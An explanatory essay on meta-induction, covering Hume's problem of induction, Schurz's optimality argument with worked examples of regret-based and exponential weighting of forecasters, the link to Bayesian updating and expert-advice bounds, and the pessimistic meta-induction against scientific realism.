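# Meta-induction: weighting rival predictions by past success, and the pessimistic argument against scientific realism

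## What is meta-induction, and why do two different arguments bear the name?

Induction is reasoning from observed patterns to unobserved cases. Meta-induction applies this reasoning to the past record of methods or theories instead of the past record of events. Philosophers use the word for two arguments that otherwise have little in common. The first is that a person faced with several rival forecasts should give more weight to the forecasters with better records. The second, the pessimistic meta-induction, is about science. Many theories that once worked well turned out to be false, and the pessimist infers that the success of today's theories is poor evidence of their truth.

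The prediction argument is meant to answer a challenge to all inductive reasoning that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. The pessimistic argument is an attack on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are close to the truth.

### Hume's problem

In Hume's example, every loaf of bread with a certain appearance has nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next such loaf to nourish them. Hume asked, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), what reasoning leads them from the loaves they have eaten to this expectation about the next one.

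Induction is hard to justify because its conclusions go beyond the evidence. In *The Problem of Induction*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon imagines that someone has drawn balls from an urn and that every black one so far has tasted of licorice. It does not follow that the remaining black balls do too, since someone might have dropped a tasteless black marble into the urn. The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that any two balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour. But that premise is partly about balls that nobody has tasted, so it needs support just as much as the conclusion did.

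Hume considered the same repair in its most general form, a principle that the course of nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his case against this principle as a dilemma, because he recognised only two kinds of reasoning that might support it. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind mathematicians use, establishes only what nobody can conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past, so using it to support the principle is circular.

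Claiming only that induction will *probably* succeed does not help. Gerhard Schurz, the philosopher who developed the prediction argument, points out in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that to show this we would have to infer induction's future success rate from its past one, which is another induction.

Hume thought that custom, or habit, makes people expect bread to nourish them, and that no reasoning could prevent such expectations. He did not conclude that people should give them up. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant to deny that induction has any justification or only to describe how the mind works. Most later readers have taken him for a sceptic. Bertrand Russell wrote that if the problem of induction has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

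### The circle, and counter-induction

Most people first answer Hume by saying that induction has worked, which Tom Sterkenburg calls the naive reply in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Salmon thought it the most natural answer, because no other method can match science's record in prediction and technology. But the step from "it has worked" to "it will work" is itself an induction, so the reply relies on the method it is meant to justify.

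Salmon showed that the problem with this kind of circular argument is worse than a lack of proof, because the same reasoning supports methods that nobody would accept. A crystal gazer can defend crystal gazing by looking into the ball and predicting that crystal gazing will succeed. If scientists may use science to justify science, the gazer can claim the same right for crystal gazing.

Salmon's sharper example is counter-induction, the rule of predicting the opposite of what has usually happened. Most Italians whom an observer has met so far had dark eyes. The inductive rule predicts that the next one will have dark eyes too, and the counter-inductive rule predicts light ones. The two rules can now speak for themselves:

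- Induction has usually succeeded in the past. Therefore, by induction, it will succeed next time.
- Counter-induction has usually failed in the past. Therefore, by counter-induction, it will succeed next time.

Both premises are true, and they describe the same facts, since induction succeeds exactly when counter-induction fails. Each conclusion follows by the rule it recommends, but the conclusions conflict because the two rules give opposite predictions. An argument form that supports both rules equally well cannot be a reason to prefer either.

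Some philosophers still defend the circular argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains the distinction they rely on. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and everyone agrees that such an argument is worthless. The argument from past success is only rule-circular, meaning that it uses a rule to reach a conclusion about that same rule. Rule-circularity is hard to avoid anywhere. People can check the reliability of memory only by relying on memory, and any attempt to justify the basic rules of deductive logic has to use them. These philosophers conclude that we may trust a basic way of reasoning until someone shows that it is unreliable, and that counter-induction's long history of false conclusions plainly shows this.

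This is a sensible policy about where to begin, but it does not answer Hume, because past failure counts against counter-induction only for someone who already expects past failure to continue. Max Black, who did most to defend self-supporting inductive arguments, accepted that they do not answer Hume's question. The comparison with logic is also weaker than it looks. Schurz points out that a world in which the laws of logic fail is hardly conceivable, whereas a world in which induction fails is easy to describe. Suppose that events strictly alternate in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and that a simple inductive rule predicts 1 in the first round and whenever at least half of the events so far have been 1s, and otherwise predicts 0. This rule is always wrong, and the opposite rule is always right. A more sophisticated inductive rule would predict the alternation correctly, but logic does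 not guarantee that the rule a person happens to use will work.

### Events and methods

When people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, they project a past pattern of events into the future. Schurz calls this object-induction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the odds of another sunrise as 1,826,214 to one, based on the number of sunrises in five thousand years of history and his own rule for estimating the chance that a run of events will continue.

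Now suppose a patient has consulted two doctors for years about a recurring complaint. One has been right about its course eight times out of ten, the other four times out of ten, and today they disagree. The patient knows neither medicine nor the doctors' reasons, but still has grounds to lean towards the doctor with the better record. This is meta-induction, because the patient projects a pattern in the doctors' success and relies on what they say for any conclusion about the illness itself.

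A meta-inductivist judges prediction methods by their past success, regardless of how they work. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) emphasizes this openness. The candidate pool contains every method whose predictions and track record are available to the meta-inductivist, and may include statistical rules, human experts, blind guessers and self-described clairvoyants. If a clairvoyant really did predict better than the scientists, she would follow the clairvoyant. She can copy whichever method has done best so far, or average the predictions and give the more successful methods more weight.

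The patient assumes that a good record will last, and Hume would ask why. The naive reply to Hume, that induction has worked so far, is itself a meta-induction in the broad sense, since it argues from a method's record to its future. If Schurz had nothing further to offer, his proposal would be circular in the same way.

He offers a mathematical proof that a suitable form of meta-induction is optimal, that is, in the long run it does as well as the best method in the pool, whatever the events turn out to be. Hans Reichenbach had tried something similar for ordinary induction in the first half of the twentieth century. Proving optimality is a more modest aim than proving reliability, which would mean showing that meta-induction is right more often than guessing. No argument could show that in advance, because in some conceivable worlds every method fails. An optimal method can still do badly.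 A patient whose doctors are both hopeless gains little from following the better one, even though no better advice is available.

Schurz then argues that if meta-induction has a justification that does not depend on past success, it is no longer circular to cite past success in favour of object-induction. Inductive methods have so far outperformed their rivals, so meta-induction supports continuing to use them. Philosophers dispute whether the justification carries over from meta-induction to object-induction.

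### Scientific realism and the success of science

The pessimistic argument is an argument against scientific realism. Scientific theories predict what people will observe, but they also describe things that nobody can observe directly, such as atoms and electromagnetic fields. Philosophers call these things the posits of a theory. Scientific realism is the view that our successful theories are at least approximately true, both about their posits and about what we can see.

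Realists say "approximately" because few of them believe that current science is right in every detail. A claim can be false and still be close to the truth. The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, so it is not a perfect sphere, but calling it a sphere is much closer to the truth than calling it flat. Realists want to say something similar about whole theories, and they often call a theory that is close to the truth "truthlike". Saying exactly what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another is harder than the example suggests.

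Realism comes with an attitude that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls epistemic optimism, the confidence that science tends to find out what the world is like, including the parts we cannot observe. Realists and anti-realists both accept that science succeeds, but they disagree about what its success is evidence for. An anti-realist can fly in aeroplanes and trust engineers' predictions while suspending judgement on whether the unobservable things in physics textbooks exist.

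The realist's main answer is the no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Colin Howson, in *Hume's Problem*, gives the reasoning in its most persuasive form. Physicists routinely predict measurable quantities to many decimal places, and the chance that a false theory would be so accurate seems too remote for a sensible person to take seriously. People make the same kind of inference in everyday life. A traveller who keeps arriving at the right street by following a map concludes that the map is fairly accurate, though she has never seen the town from above.

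Howson sets this reasoning directly against Hume, on whose view a theory's successful predictions are no evidence of whether it is true. So a realist who relies on the no-miracles argument is already taking a side on Hume's problem. The argument also leaves realism open to contrary evidence. Putnam (1975), one of the argument's best-known advocates, observed that the realist's case "turns on the success of science", and that if realism explains this success, realism must itself be a kind of scientific hypothesis. If false theories turned out to have often been highly successful, success without truth would no longer look like a miracle.

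### How the two arguments came to share a name

The pessimist says history contains such cases. Physicists once explained heat as a weightless fluid called caloric, and light as a wave in a medium called the ether that filled space. These theories had real successes, but scientists now believe that neither caloric nor the ether exists. The pessimist treats theories like these as a sample and today's theories as the next case. Larry Laudan gave the best-known version of the argument in 1981, with a list of such theories.

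The patient with two doctors was comparing rivals, and she could act on the comparison without thinking highly of either. The pessimist is more like a patient whose last six doctors all helped her but turned out to have forged their licences. Her seventh is also helping her, and she wonders whether this licence is forged too. She is extrapolating from a record of failure, with no rival doctor in mind, and the failures concern the licences rather than whether the treatment works.

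A person can therefore accept both arguments. She can rely on present-day physics for her predictions, because nothing else has a comparable record, and still doubt that the entities it posits exist. But she cannot accept the pessimistic argument if she rejects all induction, since the argument is itself an induction. A follower of Hume who rejects all induction could use it only to show realists, who do trust induction, that induction undermines their position.

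The shared name is largely an accident. In 1978 Putnam described a "disastrous" meta-induction that threatened the realism he was then defending. According to this argument, if the theoretical terms of older science referred to nothing real, the same may well turn out to be true of ours. Schurz uses the word for a method that he recommends. His programme came three decades later, with *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), and grew out of the problem of induction and results in machine learning.

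Schurz also draws on an earlier mathematical result by Putnam, who showed that for any method of predicting events, short of clairvoyance, there is some sequence of events on which it fails and another method succeeds. No form of object-induction can therefore be the best method in every possible world, which is one of Schurz's reasons for applying induction to methods instead of events.

Both arguments have other names. Computer scientists study Schurz's kind of forecasting as "online learning under expert advice", and many philosophers of science shorten the name of the other argument to "the pessimistic induction".

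## How does a meta-inductive method turn track records into a prediction?

Most meta-inductive methods average the predictions in the pool, weighting each according to the past errors of the method that made it. They differ in how they convert errors into weights, so the same records can lead to quite different predictions.

### The prediction game

Schurz studies these rules in what he calls a prediction game. Each round of the game has one event, represented by a number between 0 and 1. For rain, 1 stands for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. A graded event, such as the share of the day with sunshine, can take any value in between. Predictions are also numbers between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who is unsure about rain can predict 0.7.

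Every round goes through the same steps:

1. Each method in the pool predicts the next event.
2. The meta-inductivist looks at these predictions and at the methods' records, and makes a prediction of her own.
3. The event occurs.
4. Each method, and the meta-inductivist too, incurs a loss, a number that says how far the prediction was from the event.

The pool of methods is finite. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* explains that the meta-inductivist knows a method's current prediction either because someone announces it or because she knows the algorithm and can run it herself. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues make no assumptions about how the sequence of events arises. It may follow a law of nature, it may be random, or an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail may be choosing it.

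One small example can illustrate all the rules. Three weather forecasters predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively every day, where 1 stands for rain and 0 for a dry day. The first four days are rainy, rainy, dry and rainy, or 1, 1, 0, 1. What should the meta-inductivist predict for the fifth day?

### Three ways to measure error

She first needs a loss function, a formula that calculates a loss from a prediction and an event. The table shows three common ones, where *p* is the prediction and *e* is the event. The last two columns give the loss of the forecaster who predicts 0.9.

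| Loss | Formula | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | the distance between *p* and *e* | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Square | (*p* − *e*)² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic | −ln *p* if *e* = 1, −ln(1 − *p*) if *e* = 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Absolute loss is the simplest measure, and Schurz calls it the natural loss function. The 0.9 forecaster loses 0.1 on each of the three rainy days and 0.9 on the dry one, for a total of 1.2. The 0.5 forecaster loses 0.5 every day, for a total of 2.0. The 0.2 forecaster loses 0.8 three times and 0.2 once, for a total of 2.6. Schurz usually counts successes instead of losses. A method's score in a round is 1 minus its loss, and its success rate is its average score, so the three success rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35.

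Absolute loss rewards exaggeration when predictions are meant as probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a loss of 0.42 if she says 0.7, but only 0.30 if she says 1. Under square loss she expects 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Loss functions with this property are called proper. Logarithmic loss is also proper, but unlike the other two it has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of zero has an infinite loss if it rains.

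All three functions are convex, and averaging depends on this. A loss function is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two predictions is never greater than the weighted average of their losses. In symbols, for any predictions *x* and *y*, any event *e* and any weight *w* between 0 and 1:

loss(*wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*, *e*) ≤ *w* · loss(*x*, *e*) + (1 − *w*) · loss(*y*, *e*)

If the meta-inductivist gives equal weight to the forecasters who say 0.9 and 0.2, she predicts 0.55. If it rains, her square loss is about 0.20, while the average of their square losses is about 0.33. Her absolute loss is 0.45, exactly the average of theirs. Because both loss functions are convex, her loss in every round is at most the weighted average loss of the methods she uses.

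Without convexity, this protection disappears. Suppose the loss is 0 for predicting the event exactly and 1 otherwise. If one method predicts 1 and another predicts 0, their equally weighted average is 0.5. On any day that is either wet or dry, one of the two methods is exactly right and has no loss, but the average is wrong and has a loss of 1.

### Copying the leader

The simplest meta-inductive rule is imitate-the-best, which copies whichever method has the best record so far. If several methods tie, Schurz picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. In the example, the 0.9 forecaster has the lowest total loss, so the rule predicts 0.9 for the fifth day.

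Imitate-the-best ignores the size of the lead. Suppose the next three days are all dry. After two of them, it has rained on three days out of six, and each of the three forecasters has a total loss of 3.0. If the 0.9 forecaster comes first in the tie-breaking order, the rule still predicts 0.9. After the third of these days, the 0.2 forecaster leads with a loss of 3.2, against 3.5 and 3.9, so the prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.2 even though the records remain close. An opponent who controls the events can exploit such jumps.

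### Weights equal to success rates

An obvious remedy is to use every prediction, weighted in proportion to its source's past success. After the original four days, the success rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35. Dividing each by their sum, 1.55, gives weights of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The weighted average of the three predictions is then about 0.61.

This rule gives too much weight to bad methods. If it keeps raining three days out of four, the success rates stay the same, and so do the weights. After forty days the 0.9 forecaster has a total loss of 12, against 20 and 26 for the others, yet the rule still predicts 0.61. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* identifies this as the crucial fault of success-rate weighting, because to match the best method in the long run, a rule must stop giving weight to methods that keep doing worse.

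### Weights equal to regret

The rule that Schurz proposed in 2008 compares each method with the meta-inductivist herself. Her regret towards a method is her own total loss minus the method's total loss. If the regret is positive, she would have done better by following that method from the start. Schurz calls such a method attractive, and his rule uses the positive regrets as weights and ignores all other methods:

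weight of a method = max(0, regret towards it)

She then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so they add up to 1. In *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz (2018) write the same rule with differences in success rates. This gives the same weights because it only divides every regret by the number of rounds. They also say she should take the plain average of all the predictions at the start, or when no method is attractive.

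On the first day she predicts 0.53, the average of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. It rains, and she loses 0.47. Only the 0.9 forecaster did better, losing 0.1, so she gives him all the weight and predicts 0.9 on the second day. From then on her daily losses match his, so her regret towards him stays at 0.37. The other two forecasters' total losses stay above hers through the fourth day, so she predicts 0.9 for the fifth, as she would under imitate-the-best.

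The two rules give different predictions when the leader does badly. After the two further dry days, all three forecasters have a total of 3.0 and she has 3.37. Her regret is now the same towards each of them, so she returns to the plain average, 0.53. The third dry day raises her total to 3.9, the same as the 0.9 forecaster's, so his weight falls to zero. Her regrets towards the 0.5 and 0.2 forecasters are 0.4 and 0.7. She predicts 0.31, the average of their forecasts weighted by those regrets, whereas imitate-the-best would have switched to 0.2.

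Schurz's rule belongs to a family of rules that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) study in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook on the subject. These rules raise the positive regret to some power before using it as a weight. Schurz's rule uses a power of 1, and a higher power gives the most attractive methods a larger share of the weight. If two methods have regrets of 0.4 and 0.7, squaring the regrets raises the second method's share from 64% to 75%.

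### Exponential weights

The rule at the centre of the machine-learning theory uses an exponential function instead:

weight of a method = exp(−η × total loss)

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and η (the Greek letter eta) is a positive number called the learning rate. With η = 1, the total losses of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6 give 0.301, 0.135 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum turns these into weights of about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The prediction for the fifth day is

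0.59 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69

This prediction lies between the 0.9 of imitate-the-best and the 0.61 of success-rate weighting. Unlike success-rate weighting, the rule responds to accumulated evidence, because its weights depend on the gap between two methods' total losses, and that gap grows with every round in which the leading method does better. After forty days with the same proportion of rain, the 0.9 forecaster is 8 points ahead of his nearest rival and has more than 99.9% of the weight.

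The exponential rule developed out of a simpler voting method, the Halving Algorithm. Each method predicts 0 or 1, the master algorithm predicts whatever the majority predicts, and any method that makes a mistake permanently loses its vote. This works well if some method never errs, but if every method errs at least once, no method is left to vote. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) replaced expulsion with a penalty. Every method starts with a weight of 1. When the master makes a mistake, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each method that was wrong by a fixed number β, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With β = ½, a method penalized three times keeps one eighth of its original weight. They also described a continuous version, in which predictions and events lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the master predicts the weighted average.

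Exponential weighting applies the same idea to losses of any size. Each full point of loss multiplies a forecaster's weight by exp(−η), which plays the role of β, and a fraction of a point reduces the weight by correspondingly less. The meta-inductivist can therefore update the old weights using only the latest losses, without recalculating from the whole history. After the dry third day, she multiplies the forecasters' old weights by exp(−0.9), exp(−0.5) and exp(−0.2), or about 0.41, 0.61 and 0.82, and rescales them to add up to 1.

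### Why regret gives the same weights

At first sight this formula has left regret behind, since it mentions only the method's own loss. But using exp(η × regret) as the weight gives exactly the same predictions. Regret is the meta-inductivist's total loss minus the method's, and the exponential of a difference splits into two factors:

exp(η × regret) = exp(η × her total loss) × exp(−η × the method's total loss)

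The factor with her own loss is the same for every method, so it cancels when she divides by the sum of the weights.

The example confirms this. If she had used exponential weights with η = 1 from the start, her predictions for the first four days would have been 0.53, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.62, with a total loss of 1.93. Her regrets towards the three forecasters would be 0.73, −0.07 and −0.67, which have exponentials of 2.07, 0.93 and 0.51. Each exponential is about 6.87 times the number from the loss formula, and this factor is the exponential of her total loss. The shares are therefore again 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15.

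Exponential weights don't depend on the meta-inductivist's own record, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the beauty of the rule. Two meta-inductivists with the same pool therefore give the same methods the same weights, whereas under the 2008 rule their weights could differ if their own records did. Under absolute or square loss, the exponential rule also never cuts a method off completely. A method that has done worse than the meta-inductivist (negative regret) keeps a small weight, which shrinks quickly if the method goes on doing worse.

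### The learning rate

The learning rate determines how strongly a difference in total loss affects the weights. The same four days of weather give very different predictions as it changes:

| η | Weights of the forecasters saying 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 | Prediction for day five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.16, 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.89 |

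As the learning rate η approaches 0, the rule turns into a plain average that doesn't use the track records. As η grows, it turns into imitate-the-best, with the same weaknesses. A high learning rate works well when one method really is better and will stay so, while a low one protects against overreacting to temporary leads.

The meta-inductivist does not know which situation she is in, so she needs a way of setting η that does not rely on the answer. Schurz's current version of attractivity weighting uses exponential weights with

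η = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1))

where *m* is the number of methods in the pool and *n* the number of rounds so far. With three forecasters and four days this gives η ≈ 1.33 and a prediction of about 0.74. After 99 days it gives η ≈ 0.30. The decline does not mean that she stops learning. Total losses keep growing, so a method that is better by a steady margin still ends up with nearly all the weight, but a lead of one point counts for less after a hundred days than it did after four.

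### Bayesian updating as a special case

Bayesian statisticians combine rival forecasts by treating each forecaster as a hypothesis about the weather. They give each hypothesis a prior probability and revise that probability as evidence comes in. By Bayes's rule, the new probability is proportional to the prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed events if the hypothesis is true.

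The 0.9 forecaster gave probability 0.9 to rain on each of the three rainy days and 0.1 to no rain on the dry day, so his likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729. The likelihoods of the other two are 0.0625 and 0.0064. If each forecaster had a prior probability of one third, the priors cancel, and the posterior probabilities are about 0.51, 0.44 and 0.05.

Sterkenburg shows why this is exponential weighting under another name. Logarithmic loss in a round is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers themselves, so the total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. It follows that

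exp(−total logarithmic loss) = likelihood

The left-hand side is the exponential weight with η = 1, and the right-hand side is the Bayesian's weight before rescaling, assuming equal priors. The two methods also make the same predictions, because a Bayesian's probability of rain tomorrow is the average of the forecasters' probabilities, weighted by the current probability of each forecaster's hypothesis. If the priors are unequal, the only change is that each exponential weight starts from its prior instead of from 1.

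In the example, the Bayesian prediction is 0.69, the same as under absolute loss, but this is a coincidence because the weights are different. Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. One dry day added 2.30 points to the 0.9 forecaster's loss, which nearly erased his lead over the colleague who always says 0.5.

Betting makes these weights easier to picture. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe gamblers who bet their entire fortunes on every race, dividing the money among the horses in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose the three forecasters bet on rain or no rain in the same way. Each starts with one dollar, and a bookmaker pays back double whatever they put on the right outcome. After four days they have $1.17, $1.00 and $0.10. Their shares of the total are 51%, 44% and 5%, which are exactly the Bayesian weights.

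A Bayesian and a meta-inductivist can therefore do the same arithmetic but interpret the result differently. For the Bayesian, 0.51 is the probability that the 0.9 forecaster's hypothesis is true, given that one of the three hypotheses is. The meta-inductivist need not assume that any of them is true, which would be an odd assumption about people who each repeat the same forecast every day. She treats 0.51 as the share of influence this forecaster gets based on their track record. For this reason, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid the term "prior probabilities" and speak of initial weights.

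The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk extended the Bayesian pattern to other loss functions. He explains that his Aggregating Algorithm generalises both an earlier Bayesian method of merging forecasts and the Weighted Majority Algorithm. It replaces the logarithmic loss in the Bayesian formula with another loss, calculates the resulting total, and looks for predictions whose actual total loss is no higher. Sterkenburg notes that such predictions exist for square loss, given a suitable η, but not for absolute loss.

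### What Schurz added

Almost all of this mathematics is older than Schurz's programme. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit Littlestone and Warmuth, and independently Vovk, with introducing prediction with expert advice, and trace its roots to the theory of repeated games. The regret rule Schurz proposed in 2008 is essentially a strategy that David Blackwell used in the 1950s to prove a theorem about these games.

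The computer scientists Littlestone and Warmuth wanted to solve a practical problem. A programmer has several learning algorithms, or one algorithm with a setting that she does not know how to choose, and she suspects that one of the options will work well. Their solution is to run all the options and combine their predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted better so far.

Schurz saw that a rule of this kind is a form of induction. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz call it "meta-inductive" because it projects the observed regrets into the future. In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, Schurz used the mathematics to reply to Hume, which its inventors had not tried to do. He therefore accepts no assumptions about the events, even ones an engineer would readily make.

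Sometimes a forecaster cannot predict an average and has to say either "rain" or "dry". The usual solution in machine learning is to randomise, so that a meta-inductivist whose average is 0.69 says "rain" with a probability of 69%. This works only if the weather does not depend on her random choice, and Schurz thinks an answer to Hume cannot assume this. He therefore proposes a group of meta-inductivists. If there are a hundred, 69 say "rain" and 31 say "dry", and their average success comes close to that of the prediction 0.69. Sterkenburg agrees with the objection to randomising but considers the group a roundabout and slightly inexact way of imitating a single forecaster who is allowed to state a probability.

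## What can be proved about how well it predicts?

Schurz (2024) acknowledges in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* that nobody can prove in advance that a prediction method is reliable. But mathematicians have proved that exponential weighting is optimal, and Schurz has proved that it also dominates many of its rivals, though not all. A method dominates a rival if it never does worse than it in the long run and does better in at least one possible world.

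Long-run optimality alone is a weak guarantee, since a rule could predict badly for a thousand years and still catch up. Sterkenburg therefore wants a bound on how far behind the meta-inductivist can be after any given number of rounds, and the theorems below provide one.

### Why copying the leader fails

Suppose one forecaster predicts rain every day, another predicts a dry day every day, and the weather alternates, starting with a dry day. The meta-inductivist imitates whichever forecaster has the better record so far and breaks ties in favour of the rain forecaster. On the first day she predicts rain, and it stays dry. The dry forecaster now leads, so she copies him on the second day, and it rains. The two are level again, so she copies the rain forecaster on the third day, and it stays dry. The pattern repeats, so she is wrong every day, while each forecaster is right half the time.

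With more methods in the pool, the gap can be even larger. Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, describes deceivers, which are methods that predict correctly except when the meta-inductivist copies them. If all ten methods in the pool are deceivers, she copies each in turn, and each errs in only one round out of ten. The deceivers all have success rates of about 90%, and hers is zero. Schurz compares this to a stock market bubble.

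If a meta-inductivist copies a single method in each round, then however she chooses it, there are event sequences on which the method she copies is always wrong and some other method does much better. Schurz concludes that only rules that combine several predictions can be optimal.

Imitate-the-best works when the leader stops changing, because each change of leader adds at most about one point to its regret. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, points out that if the methods' losses are random, with the same distribution in every round, imitate-the-best's total regret stays below a fixed number however long the game lasts. Many rules that are more cautious do worse in that setting.

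The rule can also work well when the leader changes, if the changes are small. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* considers a pool that contains every constant prediction, with square loss. The leader is always the average of the events so far. After many rounds, a new event moves this average very little, and the total regret after *n* rounds is at most 8(1 + ln *n*). In the alternating weather, the leader jumps between 0 and 1, which is why copying it leads to such large losses.

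### The main theorem

Exponential weighting avoids these jumps. With the declining learning rate from the previous section, it satisfies the following bound for every sequence of events, every pool of *m* methods and every number of rounds *n*, provided that the loss function is convex and its values lie between 0 and 1:

best success rate in the pool − her success rate ≤ 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*)

For ten methods, the right-hand side is about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The bound on her total regret grows from 85 points to about 850, but this is much slower than the growth in the number of rounds, so the bound on her average regret shrinks towards zero. In the alternating weather, she loses about 518 points over 1,000 days under absolute loss, compared with 500 for each of the two forecasters and 1,000 for imitate-the-best.

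The size of the bound comes from a conflict over the learning rate η. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if η stays fixed, then

total regret ≤ (ln *m*) / η + *n*η / 8

The first term is large when η is small, because she then takes a long time to move her weight to the best method. The second term grows with η and covers the extra loss from reacting to leads that do not last. In the alternating weather example, on every second day she leans slightly towards the forecaster who is about to be wrong, and her loss is about η/4 more than if she had predicted 0.5. This averages about η/8 per day, the most the formula allows for such losses.

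If she knew the number of rounds in advance, she could choose η = √(8 ln *m* / *n*), which makes the two terms equal. Her total regret would then be at most √(*n* ln *m* / 2), or about 34 points for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. She usually doesn't know the number of rounds, but she can let η decline as the game goes on instead. This doubles the main term of the bound and adds a small constant. Schurz's figure of 1.77 is √2 + √(1/8) rounded up, where √2 comes from the main term and √(1/8) from the added constant. The added constant matters only in the first few rounds, so for long games the figure is close to 1.41.

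No other rule can improve much on this for absolute loss. Suppose a fair coin decides each event and the pool is ten people who guess 0 or 1 at random. Over 1,000 rounds, no method can lose fewer than 500 points on average. The luckiest of the ten guessers will lose about 476 on average, so the meta-inductivist can expect a regret of about 24 points whatever she does, because she is compared with whoever turns out to have been lucky. As the numbers of rounds and guessers increase, this unavoidable regret approaches √(*n* ln *m* / 2), the bound for a known number of rounds.

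She can do much better if some method in the pool is nearly perfect. If she knows that the best method will lose *L* points in total, she can choose η so that her regret is at most √(2*L* ln *m*) + ln *m*. With ten methods and a best total loss of 10 points over 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 9 points instead of 34. If she doesn't know *L* in advance, she can adjust η to the smallest loss so far, but this roughly doubles the square-root term.

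### The bound for the 2008 rule

Schurz's original rule, which uses positive regrets as weights, is also optimal but has a weaker guarantee. Its average regret is at most √(*m*/*n*), so the bound grows with the number of methods rather than with its logarithm.

| Methods | Rounds | Exponential weights | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0085 | 0.010 |
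| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.147 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.100 |

The two bounds are close for ten methods. For a thousand methods and a thousand rounds, the bound for the 2008 rule is 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss in a round can exceed 1.

The proof is short. Take all the methods towards which the meta-inductivist has a positive regret, and add up the squares of these regrets. If a regret *R* changes by *r* in the next round, its square becomes

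(*R* + *r*)² = *R*² + 2*Rr* + *r*²

Her weights are proportional to the positive regrets, and by convexity her loss is at most the weighted average of the methods' losses. The middle terms therefore add up to zero or less. Each *r*² is at most 1, since no loss exceeds 1, and a regret that was not positive before can also add at most 1. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most *m* per round and is at most *mn* after *n* rounds. So no single regret exceeds √(*mn*), and dividing by *n* shows that the average regret per round is at most √(*m*/*n*).

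*Prediction, Learning, and Games*, by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, derived this bound from a general theorem about a family of rules, but the derivation had a gap. Their errata repair it with a bound √2 times larger for this rule. The direct argument with squares does not need the extra factor.

### A full proof for logarithmic loss

Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the main theorem does not apply to it. But a simpler and stronger result holds under this loss for the Bayesian meta-inductivist, who uses exponential weights with η = 1. Sterkenburg derives it from little more than the fact that a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as each of them.

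Let *P*ᵢ be the probability that forecaster *i* gave to the whole sequence of events, which is the product of the probabilities he gave to each day's actual weather. Before the first day every *P*ᵢ is 1, so the sum of them all is *m*. The meta-inductivist's weights are always proportional to the current values of *P*ᵢ. Her probability for the next event is therefore a fraction:

(sum of all *P*ᵢ after the event) / (sum of all *P*ᵢ before the event)

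To find the probability she gave to the whole sequence, multiply these fractions for all the days. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, which leaves only the last top and the first bottom:

her probability for the sequence = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₘ) / *m*

Now choose any forecaster *k*. The sum is at least as large as *P*ₖ, so her probability is at least *P*ₖ / *m*. Total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, and taking minus the logarithm reverses the inequality:

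her total loss ≤ −ln(*P*ₖ / *m*) = (total loss of *k*) + ln *m*

This holds for every forecaster, including the best one. Dividing by the number of rounds, *n*, shows that the meta-inductivist's average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln *m* / *n*.

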